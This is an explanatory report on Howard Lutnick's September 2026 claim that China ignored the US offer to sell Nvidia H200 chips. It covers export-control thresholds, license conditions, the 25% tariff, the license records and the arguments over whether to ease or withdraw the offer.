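# Howard Lutnick's claim that China ignored Trump's offer of advanced AI chips

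## What Lutnick said, and the background to it

On September 2, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China had not taken up President Donald Trump's offer to sell it advanced American AI chips, and that the United States therefore had no need to loosen its export controls any further. The main product in the offer is the H200, a powerful processor from the California company Nvidia that is no longer among its newest. Lutnick's department writes and enforces the controls, so his opinion on changing them matters more than most. His opinion was also open to dispute, because Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter in which he spoke, Americans who follow the subject disagree about whether to sell China more chips or none at all, and the Chinese government had its own reasons for holding buyers back.

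### The remark

Lutnick was in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for the G20 Innovation Ministerial, a two-day meeting of commerce and technology ministers from the Group of 20 large economies. His department hosted it with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The ministers agreed on a text covering topics such as workforce training, AI standards and intellectual property, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). China sent a vice-minister. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) reports that Lutnick was meeting Chinese officials the day before the remark, and his program for September 2 opened with a breakfast conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

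Lutnick was asked whether Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, might consider easing technology export controls when they met in Washington later that month. *What will Trump and Xi discuss in Washington next week?* (2026), in The Straits Times, described the trip as Xi's first White House visit in a decade. "I don't think so," Lutnick answered. The Indian news agency IANS, which has the fullest wording, quotes him as saying that Trump had offered H200s and comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and that "the Chinese haven't really taken it up". He said further easing was unnecessary "because I don't think it accomplishes what it was intended to". Trump had shown "an olive branch", he said, but China had not accepted it, and "I think we're just gonna let it go".

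According to IANS, Lutnick said these words at a joint press conference with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lee (2026), in *Lutnick*, a report for the Korean paper Financial News, attributes nearly the same sentences to an interview with the business channel CNBC. The press conference is more likely because IANS reports several other answers from it, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) had issued an advisory telling reporters to expect a press conference, and Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean site iNews24, credits CNBC without mentioning an interview.

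The two reports differ in wording as well as venue, and the wording matters more. In Lee's version, Lutnick says flatly that the Chinese "did not buy the chips". In the IANS version, he says they "haven't really taken it up", which leaves room for some purchases. Lee's quotation was presumably translated into Korean and back into English, so the IANS text is the safer source for Lutnick's words, although its reference to Trump offering China "video chips" is almost certainly a mishearing of "Nvidia chips".

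### Three claims in one answer

Lutnick's answer combines a claim about what happened, a claim about why the offer existed and a claim about policy. Each needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

China did not buy the chips, though the sales figures that will confirm this are not yet in. There was already some reason for caution about Lutnick's claim when he made it. In July, Asia Times had listed the H200 among a series of "olive branches" that China was extending to Washington, citing a report in The Information that Beijing was preparing to approve purchases of up to 200,000 of the chips. Lutnick used the same metaphor for the American offer to China.

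Whether the offer failed depends on its purpose, which Lutnick did not state. The phrase "olive branch" suggests diplomacy. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* gave a more commercial account when Trump announced the decision, reporting that the White House hoped to give American companies a larger share of the world's biggest single market and to see standards built around US products. A diplomatic gesture fails as soon as the other side ignores it, but a commercial plan can fail slowly or partly succeed with a handful of large customers. Weak sales would not be a failure to anyone who thinks the point of chip policy is to keep China short of computing power.

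The policy claim, that no further easing is necessary, does not follow from the other two alone. Someone who believes China turned down the H200 because it is an old chip could conclude that the United States should offer a newer one, while someone who never liked the offer could conclude that Washington should withdraw it. Lutnick drew neither conclusion. "Let it go" seems to have meant leaving the offer open without adding to it. The administration still held roughly that position in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no additional limits, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

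Lutnick's answer was also narrower than the question, which was about technology export controls in general. Those controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but he spoke only about one class of finished processor. Jeong notes that China has limited purchases of American chips in order to build up its own chip industry. If that is the motive, a refusal to buy H200s is very weak evidence of whether Beijing would like easier access to chipmaking equipment, and it may well want the equipment even more.

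### Chips, controls and licenses

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. To run it, a computer multiplies those numbers by others and adds up the results, trillions of times over. Training it takes vastly more of the same arithmetic. An ordinary processor handles a few of these steps at a time, while an AI chip, whose design grew out of the graphics processors in gaming computers, does many thousands at once. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor must deliver the numbers quickly enough to keep it busy. Developers wire thousands of these chips together in data centers and call the resulting computing power "compute".

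A speaker at a media briefing held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that leading-edge AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips and that Chinese firms are not very good at making their own. The chips are a target for policy because the United States and its partners hold something that China needs in bulk and cannot easily replace.

Export controls require government permission before certain goods or technology may go to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Lutnick's department, writes and enforces these controls and issues export licenses, which permit particular sales. Licenses often come with conditions. Lutnick told a congressional hearing in February that the conditions on the H200 are "very detailed", as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

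BIS announces in advance how it will treat license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will nearly always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance. News reports that Washington has "lifted" a chip ban often describe a change from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with a license still required. The US also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or software, so Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, still need a license to go from the factory there to a data center in China.

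### How strong the chips are

The relevant generations of Nvidia's data-center chips are Hopper, which went on sale in 2022, followed by Blackwell and then Rubin, the newest. The H20 and the H200 are both Hopper chips. The H200 is the strongest of the Hopper line, while the H20 is weaker than the H200 because Nvidia removed much of its arithmetic power to fit under the American limits of the time. From weakest to strongest, the order is H20, H200, Blackwell, Rubin.

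The H200 is the most advanced chip on offer. Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the United States was not selling Blackwell chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026). In November, Bessent repeated that the H200 was the limit, according to the Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily (2026).

Officials and journalists often rank the chips, while the regulations use a number. In July 2025 Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip (Newsio, 2025), and by February 2026 BNN Bloomberg was describing the H200 as the company's second most advanced. These ranks are of limited help because they depend on whether one counts models or generations, and a chip's rank drops each time Nvidia releases something new.

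That number is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the count of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Multiplying by the bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The multiplication cancels most of that difference. Where the products still differ, the rules use the highest.

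Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and the rules do not count the speed gained this way. Without sparsity the figure is half that, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 296 × 8 = 2,368. By this measure, an H200 has between six and seven times the performance of an H20.

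| Chip | Generation | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, reduced for China | 296 | 2,368 |
| A100 | Ampere, the generation before Hopper | 624 | 4,992 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 4,500 | about 36,000 |

TPP measures only arithmetic, so it overstates the performance of some chips and understates that of others. The H20 kept most of Hopper's memory speed and can move about 4 terabytes of data a second between memory and processor, compared with 4.8 for the H200. When a finished model is answering users, the processor often spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the H20 comes much closer to the H200 in that work than their TPP scores suggest. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the H20 is further behind there.

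BIS also uses the measure for whole data centers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, analyzes a rule that BIS issued in November 2026. The rule applies when a data center supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 758 H200s or a little over 5,000 H20s.

### The limits on China, from October 2022 to December 2025

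The present controls date from October 2022, under President Joe Biden. BIS began to require licenses for chips that scored 4,800 or more on what became the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. The A100, then in wide use, was just over the limit. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the change a paradigm shift and the new approach "freeze-in-place". Because the limit was fixed while American chips kept improving, the gap between what Nvidia could sell at home and in China would grow every year.

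Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the processing power but had slower connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS closed that route by replacing the test of connection speed with one for how much performance a chip packs into its area, with a lower set of thresholds for mid-range chips. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to fall just below one of those thresholds, a TPP of 2,400. BIS added limits on HBM in December 2024. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

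Trump's own policy changed more than once in 2025. In April his administration put a license requirement on the H20. In July it reversed course, and Nvidia said it would resume sales. According to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025), Lutnick linked the reversal to negotiations over rare earths and magnets, for which American manufacturers depend on China. The same month, the Financial Times reported that BIS had been told to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its request for comment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). If the report was right, the controls had become something to bargain with, which may be why a reporter in Chapel Hill asked whether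 they would come up in talks with Xi.

Beijing then told its companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. According to Semafor, some people in the White House decided that the failed sales had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which no longer had to compete with the H20. They looked for a chip good enough that Beijing would let it in. On December 8, 2025, after reaching an agreement with Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*). Nine months later, Lutnick complained that the Chinese had not really taken up the offer. He was describing the second such disappointment in little more than a year, this time over a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20.

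## The terms of the H200 offer

Trump made the offer in a Truth Social post on the afternoon of December 8, 2025. He wrote that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", that Xi had "responded positively" and that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America". *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the text. Trump also complained that Biden had made American companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, presumably meaning chips like the H20.

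In the post, Trump did not say how many chips China could buy, or whether the 25% was a share of revenue, a fee or a tax. Semafor reported that other American chipmakers were eligible too. Officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it no chips, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

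The terms came five weeks later in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on licenses and a presidential proclamation on tariffs. Both took effect on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, said in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Which chips qualify

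The license rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires a chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

AMD's MI325X, named alongside the H200, only just fits within the rule's limits. AMD lists its speed at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory speed at 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set the TPP ceiling to include this chip. The "H200 offer" therefore allowed chips with about a third more arithmetic performance than the H200, though far less than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

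For chips under both ceilings, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify for this review, the exporter must include certifications with its application or commit to supplying them before export. Otherwise, BIS still presumes denial.

The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China from any other country, and for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Alibaba might get a license to install H200s in Hangzhou, but BIS would normally refuse one for an Alibaba data center in Malaysia. To qualify, Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips also have to go to the United States first.

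### Supply, volume and testing

Several of the certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that the United States has enough of the chip that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order. This covers orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not delay an American Blackwell order to fill a Chinese H200 order. The exporter must also show that the Chinese order will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This condition is demanding for Nvidia because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on closely related production processes.

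Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States for use there, measured by total processing performance (TPP). BIS counts the American sales from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to half a million to China. The limit is expressed in TPP in the regulation and in units in its introduction, but for a single model the two limits are the same.

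This ratio implicitly excludes chips made only for China, as the H20 was, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for another of the "degraded" products that Trump disliked. The ratio also largely fixed the H200's allowance from the start, because American customers had already bought most of the H200s they were going to buy and were moving to Blackwell.

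An independent laboratory must check every shipment before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. The testing guards against mislabeled or secretly improved chips, but it does not show how a buyer will use an H200.

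### The buyer, its customers and the military

Other conditions deal with how the chips are used. The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and obtain an account of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, its checks on who its clients are and whom they work for. These checks matter for AI chips because many large buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others over a network, so a company with no license could use an H200 remotely.

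The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The list must also include users elsewhere whose parent company is based in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, it could include a large part of its customers.

Some conditions extend to the models that customers train. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would be a problem for Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. BIS may have meant only to stop cloud customers from passing models to barred organizations, but the wording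 is broader.

The military conditions are stricter as written. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Barred organizations may not have remote access to the chips, or to an algorithm trained on them. These prohibitions depend on BIS's own definitions and lists, and the rule does not exclude a buyer for being on the Pentagon's separate list of companies it considers Chinese military companies.

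Nearly all the information about the chips' use has to come from the buyer. BIS reserves the right to check it by any method it considers appropriate, but an American agency has limited means of finding out who is logged in to a data center in China. The exporter has similarly limited means, and it has signed the certification. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's note on the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, uses the term "certification risk".

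### How the government takes its 25%

The government could most simply have collected the 25% by charging Nvidia for the license or taxing the export, but both are legally doubtful. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which BIS operates, also forbids fees for processing license applications. Critics had raised these objections in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales in China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

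The constitutional objection has a fairly close precedent. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbor charge as it applied to exports. The government had called it a fee for using ports, but the Court treated it as a tax because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, not the services they used. A charge of 25% of a chip's value would be even harder to present as a fee for services.

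The administration taxed the chips as imports instead. On January 14, Trump signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

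The tariff annex in the Federal Register (2026) picks out those chips by performance, using two narrow bands:

| TPP | Memory speed, in gigabytes per second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

The tariff covers a narrower range of chips than the license rule, although the law firm Gibson Dunn says the two appear designed to cover the same chips. Both cover the two main products, but they treat Nvidia's H100 differently. The H100, an older Hopper chip, has the same TPP as the H200 and slower memory, at about 3,350 gigabytes per second. It falls under the ceilings for case-by-case review and outside both tariff bands, so Nvidia could apply to sell it to China without owing the 25% tariff.

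The tariff does not apply to chips for large American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry or government. It therefore falls mostly on chips imported into the United States for re-export. NTD's *Trump Announces 25 Percent Tariff on Chips Not Used Domestically* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the tariff would apply to chips transshipped through the United States to other countries.

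An H200 for a licensed Chinese buyer therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and a laboratory tests a sample of the shipment, and then on to China. An importer who re-exports goods can normally claim back most of the duty, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The testing condition also appears to prevent companies from avoiding the tariff by using a foreign trade zone, an area inside the country that customs law treats as outside it. Companies can ship goods abroad from these zones without paying duty, but BIS requires the testing to take place in the "customs territory of the United States", which does not include the zones.

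The 25% is a tax on the chip's declared value when it enters the country, and that value may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays.

It is debatable whether routing the chips through the United States solves the legal problem. In the administration's favor, the tariff applies when a chip enters the country and does not fall only on exports. An American data center that needs less than 100 megawatts of new power for AI does not meet the annex's definition, so a company importing H200s for one would have to find another exemption or pay. On the other hand, the exemptions leave little to tax except goods bound for abroad, and BIS will consider a license only if the chips take the route on which the tax is due. The national security argument is also strained, because Trump's stated concern is American dependence on foreign chips, yet imported chips that stay in the country are mostly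 exempt while those that leave are taxed. The importers that pay the tariff are best placed to sue, and Nvidia had little reason to challenge the arrangement that let it sell the chips to China.

### The dispute over the conditions

Nvidia welcomed Trump's announcement in December, saying that sales to vetted commercial customers struck "a thoughtful balance". But in early February 2026 Reuters reported that the company had not agreed to the proposed conditions on the use of its chips in China, including the know-your-customer requirement. Lutnick responded at a congressional hearing the following week, saying that the terms had been worked out with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg.

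Reuters does not say why Nvidia had difficulty with the know-your-customer condition, but the reasons are easy to infer. Nvidia would have to answer to BIS for facts that only its customers know, and ask those customers to give the names of their own clients to an American agency. A Chinese cloud company might well refuse and buy from Huawei instead.

Lutnick was much less firm about whether the conditions would work. He deferred to Trump when asked if he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on use. He deferred again when asked about the decision to sell, saying the "complex relationship" with China was in the hands of the president and the secretary of state. He also mentioned China's use of rare earths and magnets as a weapon. The permission came after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025. Under that truce, Washington postponed for a year a rule barring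 shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese firms. In February, Lutnick defended the license terms as his department's work and the offer as the president's decision.

Nvidia and BIS evidently settled enough of their differences, because licenses followed. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) said the review and licensing process lasted "more than half a year". Lutnick later complained that China had not taken up the offer, but for a good part of the time between Trump's post and that remark, a willing Chinese buyer would still have been waiting for US approval.

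### Who received licenses

Reuters published the first detailed account of the licenses on May 14, 2026. According to a summary by the research firm TrendForce (2026), the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* gives the same limit and attributes the report to three people briefed on the licenses.

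Ten licenses of 75,000 chips each would allow up to 750,000 H200s. Records released later show that the real total was lower.

On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential government license records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The exact number, which covers both Nvidia and AMD, was 879,868, or about 26% of the request. The table shows the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and the remainder.

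| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Subtotal | 272,000 | 300,000 |
| Other approvals, both makers | 307,868 | (combined) |

AMD accounts for at least 300,000 of the approved chips, so the first group of H200 licenses permitted at most 579,868 Nvidia chips, not 750,000. The total was lower partly because some buyers had much smaller allowances than the ceiling. BYD, which mainly makes electric cars, could buy only 4,000.

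*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the American allowance for ByteDance and Tencent was "understood to be" up to 100,000 chips each, which conflicts with the records. No approval in the table is for 100,000, and ten of that size would total a million, more than BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. The tables date from May 11, so BIS could have raised some ceilings over the summer. Without evidence that it did, 75,000 per buyer from each chipmaker is the better figure. With licenses for both makes, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips in total.

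AMD's share of the offer is larger than one would expect, given that nearly everyone names the offer after an Nvidia chip. AMD's MI325X was eligible on the same terms as the H200, and its four listed licenses went to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou. The volume cap may have limited AMD more than the licenses did. If all 300,000 chips were MI325Xs, AMD would have to sell at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could ship them all, and it sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia does. AMD says it complies with American export law.

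Accounts differ on how carefully BIS examined the applications. According to the committee, every application from both companies rated the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected were smuggling fronts, and he called both "fake companies". Neither firm replied to CNBC's requests for comment, Inquisitr reports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. After the records came out, a BIS spokesperson said several government agencies take part in license decisions, and Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

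Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they could buy 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". However, some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and the January rule did not make being listed a reason for refusal. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one in four of the chips requested did not look indiscriminate. The ratio is weak evidence either way, because a company that expects cuts has an incentive to ask for more than it needs.

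Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the group of licensed buyers had grown by mid-July. The committee's tables stop in May, so they don't show who joined. The same week in July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Besides an American license, a buyer needed Beijing's approval to import the chips.

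## Lutnick's case for leaving the controls where they are

By the summer of 2026, several Chinese companies held American licenses for the H200, but very few of the chips had reached them. Lutnick concluded that Beijing had ignored a fair offer from Washington and that a bigger one would be wasted. He said this in a few sentences in Chapel Hill, but he had been making the rest of the argument in interviews and hearings for more than a year.

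Put together, Lutnick's argument is roughly as follows. The United States gains when Chinese AI developers use American chips, because they write their software for those chips, pay American companies and come to depend on a supply that Washington controls. An older chip is enough for this if it is better than what Chinese firms can make, and selling it preserves most of the American lead. Trump offered such a chip, the H200, partly as a gesture of goodwill. Chinese companies wanted it and BIS gave them licenses, so the Chinese government must be blocking the sales, and American concessions have little effect on it. Beijing would also block a stronger chip, and offering one would put more of the American lead at risk. Withdrawing the H200 would stop few shipments and might upset relations with China, so the sensible course is to leave the controls as they are.

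### His statements, from June 2025 to September 2026

On June 12, 2025, a Fox Business interviewer asked Lutnick whether the United States would provide China with advanced chips such as Nvidia's. "Of course not," he answered. Bloomberg Law's *China Having Advanced Chips 'Never on The Table,' Lutnick Says* (2025) reports him saying that this was "never on the table." He also retold Bessent's joke from the trade talks that if China wanted no export controls, it could send the United States its hypersonic missiles and quantum computers. "Everyone laughed," Lutnick said. The joke works only if both sides assume that such things are not for trade. At the time, the administration was blocking even the H20.

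A month later the administration had changed its position on the H20, and Lutnick explained why on CNBC. He said China would get only America's fourth-best chip, "the fourth one down". Because China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, he said, the United States had to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and their software. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* has the fullest version of these remarks. His reasoning was close to Nvidia's. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that Jensen Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips keeps China dependent and discourages it from developing alternatives.

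In November 2025, while the White House was considering whether to allow H200 sales to China, Lutnick said publicly that the decision was Trump's. He repeated that position at the February hearing, after Trump had decided.

Lutnick gave his most detailed account to the Senate Appropriations Committee on April 22, 2026. "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," he said, adding that this included Blackwell. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, replied that she had intelligence that top-quality chips were going to China, but she did not describe it. "They have not bought any as of today," Lutnick told her. According to the Washington Examiner, he also told Senator Chris Coons that Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy the H200, but the central government had not let them "because they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry".

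The claim that China had bought nothing fits the other evidence from that spring. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, published in May by the Washington think tank CSIS, still found no reports of H200s reaching China. By September, Lutnick was saying more loosely that China hadn't "really" taken up the offer, which was safer once Kessler had told Congress that a very small quantity had arrived.

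Throughout these fifteen months Lutnick held that China would not get the best American chips, but almost all of the policy on lesser chips changed. In June 2025 the administration would not let China have an H20, in July it was ready to allow sales, and by January 2026 it had written rules for selling a chip with more than six times the processing power. A promise to keep back "our best stuff" is compatible with all three positions. It also becomes weaker as Nvidia releases new products, because once Rubin replaces Blackwell at the top of the range, Lutnick could allow Blackwell sales too and still keep his promise.

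Trump has said something similar. ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that he told Fox News in Shenzhen in November 2026 that in two or three years he would say "go ahead" to Blackwell sales because Nvidia would have something newer. His term ends in January 2029, so he may not be the one to decide. About ten days later he ruled out selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The two statements are consistent if the second was about the present.

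Lutnick's stated purpose also changed, which matters more to his argument. He described a commercial strategy in July 2025 and an olive branch in September 2026. If the aim is to stay one step ahead of Chinese chipmakers, the limit has to rise as they improve, and a chip that was attractive in 2025 will eventually stop being so. In a November CNBC interview reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump called the H200 "semi-obsolete" and said there was "not even a big market for it". By Lutnick's July 2025 reasoning, an obsolete chip would be a reason to offer a newer one. He can defend a fixed limit only if he has dropped that reasoning or thinks it has failed, which may be what he meant in Chapel Hill when he said the offer had not accomplished its purpose.

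### From the H200 to Blackwell

Beijing reportedly wanted Blackwell even though it turned down the older H200, and Lutnick's own explanation of the refusal makes this plausible. If the Chinese government is protecting its chip industry, it should be strictest about imports that compete with what Chinese firms already make. A foreign chip that is further ahead of Huawei's competes with them less directly, and China gives up more by refusing it. On that view, the H200 could have been too weak to justify the damage to Huawei, while Blackwell would be strong enough.

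Lutnick's best reply is that the United States has already tried offering a better chip. Beijing turned its companies away from the H20 in 2025, Trump then offered the H200, and more than four months later China had still bought none. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, and Blackwell doubles that of the H200. If the larger improvement did not change Beijing's mind, the smaller one might not either. Beijing might even be more afraid of Blackwell if it wants Chinese engineers to get used to domestic chips, since they would be less willing to give Blackwell up. It could also want permission to buy Blackwell as a diplomatic concession, without letting its companies rely on the chip.

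This reply was good in April but weaker by the end of the year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the same quarter as Lutnick's remark, so a fair number of chips did get in once Beijing allowed them. The better chip seems to have succeeded to some extent where the H20 had failed, though later than Washington hoped. This is slight evidence that quality matters to Beijing, although the delay could also mean that something else had changed.

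Lutnick could also say that he would refuse to sell Blackwell however much China wanted it. His April testimony amounts to this, and many people who distrust the H200 offer would agree with him. But if Washington would not sell Blackwell under any circumstances, China's lack of interest in the older H200 can't be the reason for withholding Blackwell.

The inference is more useful for smaller kinds of easing that stay below the present ceiling, such as a larger volume allowance, fewer questions about a buyer's remote users or an end to the 25% tariff. Here the evidence mostly supports Lutnick. The big Chinese cloud companies had licenses by May, and exports were still trivial in July, as Quaggin reported. American terms were therefore probably not holding back most of the chips, though they may have contributed. Prokerala's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026), which carries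 the IANS story, reports that Lutnick also said Beijing had expressed concerns about the offer. He did not say what they were, but they could easily include the questions about remote users.

### The case for withdrawing the offer

Even if everything Lutnick said about the H200 is true, one could still conclude that the United States should stop offering it. An offer that nobody takes up earns no revenue and makes no developer dependent on American technology, but it lets Beijing decide when to buy. Beijing could allow a large purchase when Chinese factories are behind schedule, then stop buying when they catch up. The chips would ease China's worst shortages without making it dependent on Nvidia.

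Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports that in late November Congress was rushing to pass a bill barring sales of any Nvidia chips to China for 18 months. Trump did not seem very attached to the sales either. AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026) reports that he told reporters on November 20, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States needs Chinese developers to be addicted to its technology.

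The best answer to the critics is that withdrawing the offer would have drawbacks too. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said Xi had welcomed it, so cancelling it would look like a hostile act. Cancelling it while China was buying few chips would also have kept few out of Chinese data centers. The offer also gives Alibaba and Tencent a reason to press their own government for permission to import, without further effort by Washington. Trump made a related point in the same remarks on November 20, when he said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent also opposed new legislation, although his reason was that existing rules needed enforcing. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), which discusses a bipartisan bill that also covered chipmaking equipment, quotes him as saying, "We have all the rules we need."

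This answer works only while China buys few chips. If China starts buying many, leaving the offer open is no longer low-risk, and Lutnick can no longer say that China has ignored it. The decision then depends on whether the chips help Chinese AI more than the sales help the United States, which can't be determined from a record of who accepted what.

### The truce

Lutnick had another reason to leave the chip controls unchanged. They are linked to a trade truce, and either tightening or loosening them could disturb it. He barely mentioned this in Chapel Hill, though it is probably a better reason than the one he gave.

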